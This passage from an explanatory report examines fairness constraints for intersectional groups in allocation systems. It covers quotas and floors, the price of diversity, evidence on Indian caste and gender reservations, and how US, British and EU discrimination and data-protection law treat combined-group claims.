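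If both factors are 0.5, the total is 83.0 without floors, 89.6 with proportional floors for women and minority applicants, and 90 with floors for every combination. The single-attribute floors recover about 95% of the loss. The better argument for combined-group floors is that they are reliable when the strength of the bias is unknown, because they give 90 at either level of bias, while proportional single-attribute floors give 89.6 here and 60 at the other level.

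Single-attribute floors can also be enough when penalties add instead of multiplying. Suppose the evaluator sees 80% of the true value of majority women, 70% for minority men and 50% for minority women. The evaluator sees no gain from the swap, since 1 − 0.8 − 0.7 + 0.5 = 0. Mehrotra and colleagues prove that in such cases some single-attribute floors recover almost all the value.

The model's most questionable assumption is that true values follow the same distribution in every group. Suppose minority women's true values run only from 0 to 0.5, perhaps because they went to worse schools. The best selection then includes 12 minority women and has a total of 81. Taking 30 people from each combination gives 78.75, which is better than having no floors under extreme bias (75) but slightly worse than having none when both factors are 0.5 (79.2). Without any bias, the floors lower the total by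 2.25.

Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of independent draws from one distribution may be unrealistic. They also treat the bias as fixed and don't model how applicants and evaluators might respond to the floors.

### The price of diversity

The usual measure of how much constraints lower the total score is the price of diversity. It is the best total score without the constraints divided by the best total score with them.

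A price of 1 means that the constraints cost nothing. The table applies this to the example with both bias factors at 0.5.

| Floors | Total the evaluator sees | True total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2 | 83.0 |
| 60 women, 60 minority | 50.8 | 89.6 |
| 30 from each combination | 50.6 | 90.0 |

The floors for every combination have a price of diversity of 54.2/50.6, or 1.07, when totals are computed from the evaluator's scores. Yet they raise the true total by more than 8%. The two results differ because the price of diversity assumes the scores are correct, while the model assumes they are distorted. An institution can't tell from its scores alone which assumption is right. It needs other evidence, such as how people did later, including people it rejected.

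Bredereck and colleagues call the price a purely technical concept, because a diverse committee may bring benefits that the score leaves out. The price has no upper limit in general, since the rules may force an institution to choose people with very low scores. They show that the price is at most 2 for a committee split equally between two groups, provided that a new member never adds more to the score of a larger committee than to that of a smaller one.

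To see why, suppose the best committee without the rule has too many men. Its men can fill the men's places on two balanced committees that both keep all its women, so everyone on the original committee sits on at least one of the two. The two committees' scores add up to at least the original committee's score, so one of them must score at least half as much. The ratio of the best score without the rule to the best balanced score reaches 2 if only the men contribute to the score.

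Since 1989, Singapore's government has capped each ethnic group's share of the flats in a public housing block to prevent enclaves. The caps are 87% for Chinese residents, 25% for Malays and 15% for Indians and others. In *The Price of Diversity in Assignment Problems*, Benabbou, Chakraborty and colleagues (2017) prove that such caps reduce the maximum total benefit residents can get from their flats by at most a factor of 1 divided by the smallest cap, here 1/0.15, or about 6.7.

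The proof starts from the best assignment without caps and, wherever a group exceeds its cap in a block, takes flats from the members who benefit least. Even a group that filled the whole block would keep a fraction of its benefit at least equal to its cap. The best total benefit without caps reaches 6.7 times the best total with caps only if all the benefit comes from Indian and other residents living in one block. If each ethnic group benefits equally on average, the upper limit on this ratio falls to 1.43.

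Adding an attribute weakens these guarantees. If Singapore split each cap equally between two income classes of the same size, the smallest cap would be 7.5%. The worst-case limit would double to 13.3, and the limit with equal average benefits to 2.87. The actual value could be far below these limits.

### Caste quotas and women in engineering colleges

Evidence on rejected applicants is rare, but Bertrand, Hanna and Mullainathan (2009), in *Affirmative action in education*, collected some for engineering colleges in one Indian state. The state reserved 16% of places for Scheduled Castes (SC), 21% for Scheduled Tribes and 14% for Other Backward Classes (OBC). Horizontal reservations within these quotas covered groups such as military personnel and descendants of freedom fighters, but not women.

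The researchers obtained everyone's results from the 1996 entrance exam. Between 2004 and 2006 they looked for 1,984 households of applicants who had scored fairly near the cutoffs, and 721 took part. They put all the applicants on one list to see who would have got in without reservations, assuming that either 50% or 70% of those offered a place would enrol. They left out the Scheduled Tribes because most of those applicants got in.

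| | Displaced by the reservations | Admitted because of them |
|---|---|---|
| Parents' monthly income | Rs 14,088 | Rs 8,340 |
| Head of household has at least a master's degree | 41% | 14% |
| Women | 23% | 16% |

The reservations moved places to poorer families but also from women to men. The shift from women to men appeared under both assumptions about enrolment but was statistically significant only under the 50% assumption. In the survey, women were 20% of upper-caste applicants, 14% of SC applicants and 11% of OBC applicants, so moving places from upper-caste applicants to SC and OBC applicants also moved them to groups with a smaller share of women.

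Attending engineering college raised lower-caste students' later incomes by an estimated Rs 3,500 to 6,200 a month. The estimated loss to the displaced upper-caste students was larger, which would mean the admissions policy lowered total income. But Bertrand and colleagues warn that the sample is too small for strong conclusions, and income is only one measure of how a college place benefits a student.

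*Affirmative action, education and gender* finds a similar imbalance at school level, where India's policies for Scheduled Castes increased literacy and the completion of primary and secondary school only among males. A quota for women may help offset this imbalance. *Does Affirmative Action Work?* studies more than 200 engineering colleges with quotas for both disadvantaged castes and women, and finds that the programme raised attendance among the students it targeted, especially at better colleges. However, higher attendance among disadvantaged castes and among women does not guarantee that women from those castes gain.

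### Women's seats and caste representation

A quota for women can also change the mix of castes among those elected. Only women can stand in a seat reserved for women, so the winner's caste depends on the castes of the potential female candidates. If lower castes make up 40% of viable male candidates but 25% of viable female ones, reserving a seat for women lowers the chance that a lower-caste candidate wins it. If the percentages are reversed, it raises the chance.

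Lee and Karekurve-Ramachandra (2019), in *Competing Inequalities?*, tested this idea on local elections in Delhi. Officials there chose at random which seats to reserve for women, so differences between reserved and unreserved seats are probably due to the reservation. Few seats had caste quotas. India doesn't publish candidates' castes, so the researchers identified those of nearly all the winners through fieldwork.

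Reserving a seat for women made the winner 8.7 percentage points more likely to come from a caste with less traditional gender norms. The gains went to Hindu upper castes, particularly Brahmins and Banias, while OBC representation fell. Winners in reserved seats were neither richer nor better educated than winners elsewhere. Castes that expressed more support for women's rights in opinion polls tended to gain, which suggests that attitudes to women in politics mattered more than wealth.

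The true effect on the supply of independent female politicians may be larger. Some male politicians have a woman run as their proxy, which leaves the caste mix unchanged, and this appeared to be much more common among the lower castes.

Village councils show the opposite pattern. *Identities and public policies*, which uses a rural survey from 2005–06, finds that high-caste women participate less in politics than low-caste women because high castes restrict women's movement outside the home more strictly. Ideas for India's *Political reservations for women and policy influence of low castes in India* reports that councils without a reserved presidency favoured the policies that men and high castes preferred. Reserving the presidency for women cancelled both biases, while reserving it for low castes reduced only the influence of high castes.

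Both results fit the theory, and together they show that a quota's side effects in one place can't be predicted from those in another without data on the candidates. A combined-group floor would protect OBC women in Delhi, but the village evidence gives no similar reason to add one in the villages.

### Where to stop dividing groups

If floors for women and for minority applicants can miss minority women, a floor for minority women can miss those from the north, and so on until every group has one member. Kong raised this problem about choosing subgroups.

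One answer is to stop subdividing groups when they become too small. Mehrotra and colleagues' guarantee requires a pool that grows roughly in proportion to *p* × 4^*p*, where *p* is the number of groups that face bias, so going from two groups to four multiplies the required pool by 32. This limits what an institution can do, but as Himmelreich and colleagues argued, it doesn't weaken the claims of people in small groups.

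Under the model, combined-group constraints may also be unnecessary where the penalties for each attribute simply add together, because single-attribute floors can then be enough. This is a better reason to leave them out than group size, but it requires enough data to estimate the interaction between attributes.

A more practical rule is to add a constraint when an existing one has caused measurable harm. The University of Wisconsin–Madison describes a project on Indian electoral quotas that takes this approach. If a quota for women or a caste worsens representation on another attribute, such as education, sub-quotas might be justified, for example for literate and illiterate women. This rule would have picked out the OBCs in Delhi, but it can detect harm only on attributes that somebody has recorded.

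### Fixed categories, false claims and better-off members

Another objection is that quotas make the categories they use more rigid. People must officially belong to a category to claim a place, and groups with guaranteed places have a reason to defend those places. India's experience gives this some support. The reservations in its original constitution were due to expire in 1960, but according to Bertrand and colleagues, the country has extended them several times. A commission set up in 1953 recommended reservations for 2,399 "backward" castes, and one set up in 1978 identified 3,747.

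Supporters reply that the categories shaped people's lives long before the quotas did, and that nobody can detect discrimination without records. Neither point answers the worry about permanence, though regular reviews could if legislators were willing to let a quota lapse. The design of the rule also matters. Separate pools reserve a fixed set of places for every combination of groups, whereas minimum guarantees like India's horizontal reservations stop affecting the selection once enough members qualify on their scores.

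Quotas also reward people for claiming membership. In the engineering exam, the estimated cutoff was 490 out of 900 for upper castes and 182 for Scheduled Castes, so a successful false claim could be worth about 300 points. Each extra attribute adds a claim that applicants can make and officials have to check. Aygün and Bó's rule for Brazil removes the reason to hide a true claim but increases the reward for inventing one. Institutions can respond by relying on attributes that are well documented and hard to change, but these may not be the best indicators of disadvantage.

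Finally, critics say that quotas help the better-off members of a disadvantaged group. The engineering study partly supports this. The households of SC and OBC applicants had incomes about three times what typical urban households from the same groups spent, and the heads of these households were far more likely to have a college degree. But the students who gained places were still much poorer than those they displaced. *Affirmative Action in Higher Education in India* finds the same for the class of 2008 at an elite engineering institution.

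A quota can miss the poorest members of a group and still move places to poorer families. India's Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that the reservation of public jobs for Other Backward Classes must exclude the group's richer members, the "creamy layer". Brazil sets income limits for some of its quotas. Both remedies divide the group again by income, so anyone who accepts them has to decide when to stop dividing.

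## What discrimination law requires, permits and forbids

A guaranteed minimum allocation for minority women may be illegal even if it is good policy. Three kinds of law apply. The first determines whether a minority woman can sue over treatment that neither minority men nor other women received. The second limits how far an institution may use race or gender in choosing people, and the third, data protection law, governs whether it may record those attributes at all. A country can be permissive in one area and strict in another. US courts, for example, mostly accept claims based on a combination of attributes, but US universities may not reserve places by race.

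### Combined claims in US courts

Four years after the trial judge in *DeGraffenreid* refused to treat Black women as a protected class, a federal appeals court took the opposite view. In *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), an employee in Texas alleged that her employer had refused to promote her because she was a Black woman. The employer had promoted a Black man, which undermined a claim about race alone. The Fifth Circuit held that discrimination against Black women can exist even without discrimination against Black men or white women. It noted that Title VII joins race, sex and the other grounds with "or."

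The Fifth Circuit built on the "sex-plus" cases. In *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971), a company refused to hire women with pre-school children but hired men who had them. Between 75% and 80% of the people it hired for the job were women, so a count by gender would have shown no problem. The Supreme Court held that the company could not have one hiring policy for mothers and another for fathers. The Fifth Circuit reasoned that if the law protected women with small children, it must also protect Black women, since race is itself a protected ground.

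Courts have differed on how far to allow claims that combine attributes. In *Judge v. Marsh* (1986), a trial court in Washington allowed a protected attribute "plus" only one other characteristic, warning that discrimination law would otherwise become a "many-headed Hydra". *Lam v. University of Hawai'i* (1994) concerned a woman of Vietnamese descent who had applied to direct a law school programme. The trial court found no discrimination, partly because the hiring committee had looked favourably on an Asian man and a white woman. The Ninth Circuit reversed, since Asian women can face stereotypes that Asian men and white women do not. In *Frappied v. Affinity Black Hawk Gaming* (2020), the Tenth Circuit allowed older women to bring claims under Title VII, although a different statute covers age discrimination.

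Plaintiffs who are allowed to bring a combined claim may still be less likely to win. *Multiple Disadvantages* (2011), by Best, Edelman and colleagues, studied a sample of federal employment opinions covering 35 years and found that plaintiffs with combined claims were half as likely to win as those who alleged a single basis. Some of the difference may come from the kinds of cases that people bring as combined claims.

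The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1137* (2024) amends the state's civil rights laws to clarify that they prohibit discrimination based on the intersection of two or more protected traits, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Discrimination claims* (2024). Claims are therefore not limited to one "plus". The laws cover businesses, public education, employment and housing, which include most of the allocation systems discussed so far. The change took effect on 1 January 2025 and affirms the decision in *Lam*, according to JD Supra's *Senate Bill 1137*.

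### Britain's dormant section 14

Great Britain's Equality Act 2010 contains a section on combined discrimination, section 14, that no government has brought into force. It would prohibit treating someone less favourably because of a combination of any two of age, disability, gender reassignment, race, religion or belief, sex and sexual orientation. Under the wording in *Combined discrimination* (2019), the claimant would not have to prove discrimination on each characteristic separately. This would change the law, because in *Bahl v. Law Society* (2004) the Court of Appeal required separate findings on race and on sex.

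The section covers only direct discrimination, according to the official notes to the *Equality Act 2010* (2010), so it would not help someone harmed by a neutral-looking rule. A disabled Black woman would have to choose two of her three characteristics to base a claim on. Class is not a protected characteristic, and the equalities minister Olivia Bailey (2025), in a written answer headed *Equality Act 2010*, told Parliament that the government had no plans to add any.

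Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to strengthen protection against dual discrimination. Lewis Silkin's *Call for evidence on equality law changes* (2025) reported that the government still intended to commence section 14. Full Fact's *Is the government on course to introduce a new Race Equality Act?* (2026) reported that a year later the section was not in force and the promised Equality (Race and Disability) Bill had not appeared. On 29 October 2026 the government published its response to the consultation. The next steps summarised in the Office for Equality and Opportunity's *Equality law call for evidence* (2026) include guidance on how the law protects against combined discrimination, but guidance can't create a new claim, and the steps don't include commencing section 14.

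In the same summary, the government commits to bringing into force the socio-economic duty, which requires public bodies to consider inequality of outcome when making strategic decisions. The duty brings class into policy but gives individuals no right to sue over it.

In March, the equalities minister Seema Malhotra (2026) published sample clauses on pay reporting instead of a full draft bill. Employers with at least 250 staff would report their pay gaps by ethnicity and by disability, as they have done by gender since 2017. None of the figures she lists covers a combination of attributes, so the reports could miss low pay among minority women, the same problem as with the totals for the 20 flats.

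### The European Union: combined claims about pay

In *Parris v. Trinity College Dublin* (2016), the EU's highest court held that two grounds combined cannot amount to discrimination if neither does separately. Parris's pension scheme would pay a survivor's pension to his partner only if the couple had married or entered a civil partnership before he turned 60. Ireland did not allow gay couples to do either until he was 64. The court found no discrimination by sexual orientation or by age, so the combined claim failed.

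Under the Pay Transparency Directive of 2023, national courts hearing a case on gender pay discrimination can take account of a combination with other grounds, such as ethnic origin or disability, according to a summary by the European Parliament. Member states had until 7 June 2026 to write this into national law. But the directive does not require employers to collect extra data on attributes other than sex. A Roma woman can now argue that her employer underpays Roma women, but the pay reports the directive requires will not help her prove it.

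### Racial floors in the United States

Fixed racial quotas have been unlawful in US university admissions since *Bakke* (1978), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a medical school that set aside 16 of its 100 places for minority applicants. Universities could still weigh race as one factor among many until *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) ended that. The Court applied strict scrutiny, under which a racial classification must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. It objected that the universities' goals were too vague to measure and that categories such as "Asian" were too broad. It also reasoned that because admissions are zero-sum, an advantage for some applicants disadvantages others. Applicants may still write about how race has affected their lives, and universities may credit the character or ability this reveals.

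Classifications by sex face a less demanding test than classifications by race. A floor for Black women still faces the stricter test, because it classifies people by race as well as by sex.

Since 1991, Title VII has also prohibited US employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race or sex. If a court treats a hiring model's score as a score on such a test, employers could not use the separate cutoffs that Morina and colleagues propose, or rank applicants within their own group as Hu and colleagues do.

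### Disparate impact since 2025

Disparate impact is the American term for indirect discrimination. Its legal basis differs between statutes, so recent federal policy has affected some institutions much more than others.

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, which include most universities and housing authorities. For decades, federal regulations issued under it also banned criteria with a discriminatory effect (disparate impact). In April 2025 an executive order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The Department of Justice (2025) repealed its Title VI disparate-impact rules that December, and the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) did the same the following June. The Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private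 plaintiffs could not enforce such rules, so nobody else can enforce a department's rules once it stops doing so.

For employers, by contrast, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII itself in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Federal agencies can decline to bring such cases, but rejected applicants can still sue.

The Justice Department argues that an institution which fears liability for unequal totals will deliberately use race to balance them. It quotes the order's principle that "people are treated as individuals, not components of a particular race or group", which is a direct rejection of group constraints. The Department's argument against disparate-impact law goes too far, because an institution can defend a criterion that serves a real need, and if the defence fails, it can drop the criterion without preferring anybody. But a cautious institution may well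 find it cheaper to balance its totals than to defend the criterion in court.

### Preferences for women in EU law

European law allows more, at least for gender. The EU's Court of Justice has drawn the limits in a series of cases about public employers:

| Case | Rule | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Kalanke* (1995) | An equally qualified woman automatically gets the post if women are under-represented | Unlawful |
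| *Marschall* (1997) | The same, unless reasons specific to a male candidate tip the balance | Lawful |
| *Badeck* (2000) | At least half of certain training places go to women | Lawful |
| *Abrahamsson* (2000) | A sufficiently qualified woman gets the post ahead of a better-qualified man | Unlawful |

An employer may use gender to break a tie if it also considers each candidate individually. The court was more lenient about training places because they offer a chance to qualify for a job instead of the job itself, and because men could also train elsewhere. Most floors involve passing over higher scorers, so they would be unlawful for ordinary public posts under *Abrahamsson*. A tie-break has little effect when scores are precise, because few candidates tie.

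An employer could create more ties by scoring less precisely. Cheshire Police tried this under a similar British rule, treating all 127 candidates who had passed its interviews as equally qualified and then giving priority to some groups. In 2019 an employment tribunal ruled in favour of a rejected white heterosexual man, because the candidates were not equally qualified.

Under a 2022 directive on company boards, large listed companies that fall short of the gender target must give priority to an equally qualified candidate of the under-represented sex. In exceptional cases, "other diversity policies" may justify choosing the other candidate. This exception presumably lets a company consider a second attribute, for example by preferring a man from a minority group to a woman from the majority, but the directive gives no formula for deciding when it applies.

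### Income, region and school as substitutes

Allocation systems can legally set floors for some attributes, such as income and region, almost anywhere. US courts require only a rational basis for classifications by income or region, a test that governments rarely fail. Floors for disability are usually legal too. The Americans with Disabilities Act does not let people without a disability sue for being passed over, and Germany requires employers with 20 or more staff to fill 5% of their posts with severely disabled people.

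An institution can run into legal difficulty when it picks a neutral attribute because it expects a particular racial result. Thomas Jefferson High School, a selective public school in Virginia, dropped its entrance exam and guaranteed places to the top students of every local middle school. The Asian American share of offers fell from 73% to 54%. The parents who sued compared the new share with the old one, but the Fourth Circuit compared it with the Asian American share of applicants, which was about half, and ruled for the school in 2023. The result therefore depended partly on the choice of baseline. The Supreme Court declined to take the case. In guidance from July 2025, the Justice Department nevertheless warned recipients of federal money that targeting places or institutions for their racial makeup can be an unlawful proxy for race. The guidance doesn't bind courts, but a university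 that depends on federal grants may be unwilling to risk violating it.

These substitutes also work less well than their supporters hoped. Chicago's selective high schools admit some pupils on score alone and divide the other places equally among four tiers of neighbourhoods, ranked by disadvantage. In *The Efficiency of Race-Neutral Alternatives to Race-Based Affirmative Action*, Ellison and Pathak (2021) calculated that racial quotas could have achieved the same racial mix at the two most selective schools with about a quarter of the fall in entrance scores that the tiers caused. The quotas would also have admitted more low-income pupils than the tiers did.

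At the University of California, affirmative action raised the enrolment of under-represented minorities by over 20%, according to Bleemer's *Affirmative Action and Its Race-Neutral Alternatives* (2023). A later policy that guaranteed admission to the top students of each high school raised it by less than 4%. Brazil's income quotas alone did not raise the share of Black students.

The housing office can show why a substitute is imprecise. Suppose 40 of its 100 applicants are minority applicants, of whom 28 live in the north and 12 in the south:

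| | Minority | Majority | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| South | 12 | 48 | 60 |

The office wants minority applicants to get 10 of the 20 flats but may not use race. If each district's flats go to the two groups in proportion to their numbers there, the office has to give the north 12 flats and the south 8 to reach that target. Minority applicants then get 8.4 flats in the north and 1.6 in the south. But a minority applicant in the south has a 13% chance of a flat, compared with 25% under a direct floor, while a majority applicant in the north has a 30% chance.

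The method is even weaker for combined groups. Women are about half the people in almost every district, income band and mixed school, so moving flats between districts does not shift them from minority men to minority women. The closest stand-in for minority women would be women from the north. A floor for them would not use race, but it would still have to pass the legal test for sex, and the flats might all go to women from the majority group who live there.

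### Collecting sensitive data

An institution can't check how its system treats a combined group without knowing who belongs to it. EU data protection law gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not to gender, age, income or region. France's family benefits fund, for instance, could check how its model treats lone mothers without an exemption for special categories, but would need one to check how it treats Muslim mothers.

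The AI Act of 2024, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, created an exemption for detecting and correcting bias. It applied only to providers of "high-risk" systems, which include tools for hiring and for deciding on welfare benefits. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, replaced this exemption with a broader one in Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems and the providers and users of other AI systems and models. An employer that buys a hiring tool can therefore now rely on the exemption directly, instead of depending on the vendor.

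The conditions remain strict:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data, secures it and controls who has access.
- No other party receives or accesses it.
- The organisation deletes it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary.

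Several of these make small groups harder to check. An employer with four disabled minority applicants a year would need many years of data to learn anything about them, and the deletion rule limits how long it can keep that data. Pooling data with other employers, as New York's Local Law 144 allows, looks difficult if no other party may have access. The article expressly creates no duty for newly covered organisations to look for bias. It also applies only to AI, so a housing office that ranks people by a simple points table needs another legal basis.

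Permission to process sensitive data does not include permission to use it to favour anyone, and British law makes this explicit. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations use data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality, but not to make decisions about a particular person. Under that provision, an employer could use the data to discover that it rejects most disabled minority applicants, but not to move one of them up the list.

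In the United States, the rules on collecting data about race and sex vary by sector. Lenders generally may not ask applicants for their race or sex, except for mortgages, where federal law requires them to collect it. Auditors of other loans often estimate race from surnames and addresses, which adds classification errors to the uncertainty already caused by small groups. In August 2025 the Education Department announced that colleges would have to report admissions by race and sex, to check that they were obeying the Harvard ruling. Auditors can use such a table to find a missing combined group, but it can also be used as evidence that a college has been balancing its totals.

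### Comparators, causes and group totals

Fairness constraints apply to the numbers and rates in an allocation. In court, a claim of direct discrimination needs a comparator, meaning someone in a similar position whom the institution treated better or would have treated better. The difference in treatment must also have been because of the protected characteristic.

The original 20 flats, where minority women and majority men got nothing, show how much depends on the comparator:

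| Claim | Claimant's group | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Race alone | Minority applicants, 20% | Majority applicants, 20% |
| Sex alone | Women, 20% | Men, 20% |
| Sex-plus, as in *Frappied* | Minority women, 0% | Minority men, 40% |
| Section 14 | Minority women, 0% | Majority men, 0% |

Britain's section 14 compares the claimant with someone who shares neither characteristic. It would compare a minority woman with a majority man. In the standard textbook case of a hidden combined group, no majority man got a flat either, so the provision would not cover her even if a government brought it into force. It suits cases in which both attributes count against the claimant, as they did for migrant mothers in Rotterdam.

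Even with the American comparator, a minority woman would struggle to prove that she was rejected for being a minority woman. If the office selected applicants in order of score, that was not its reason, and she would have to challenge the scoring as indirect discrimination. Selection rates would then count as evidence, but the office could still win by justifying its scoring, whereas a floor applies even when the scoring is justified.

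Fair overall results don't protect an institution from a discrimination claim. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates passed a written test for promotion, compared with 80% of white candidates. The state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white candidates and argued that its final figures were fair. The Supreme Court held that this was no defence, because Title VII protects each individual whom the test unjustifiably excluded.

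Audits that alter records come closer than tables of selection rates to providing the evidence a court needs. The Rotterdam audit isolated the effect of gender by giving every claimant a comparator. Changing two attributes separately and then together would show whether the combination has a separate effect. Selection rates can't show this, but they better show who is missing from the result.

Courts also consider when an adjustment is made. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because no Black candidate had scored high enough for immediate promotion. The Supreme Court ruled against the city, but added that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design one that is fair to every race. Most constraint methods instead adjust the selection after the applicants are known. The search for new score weights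 does this too, even though it applies a single formula to everyone.
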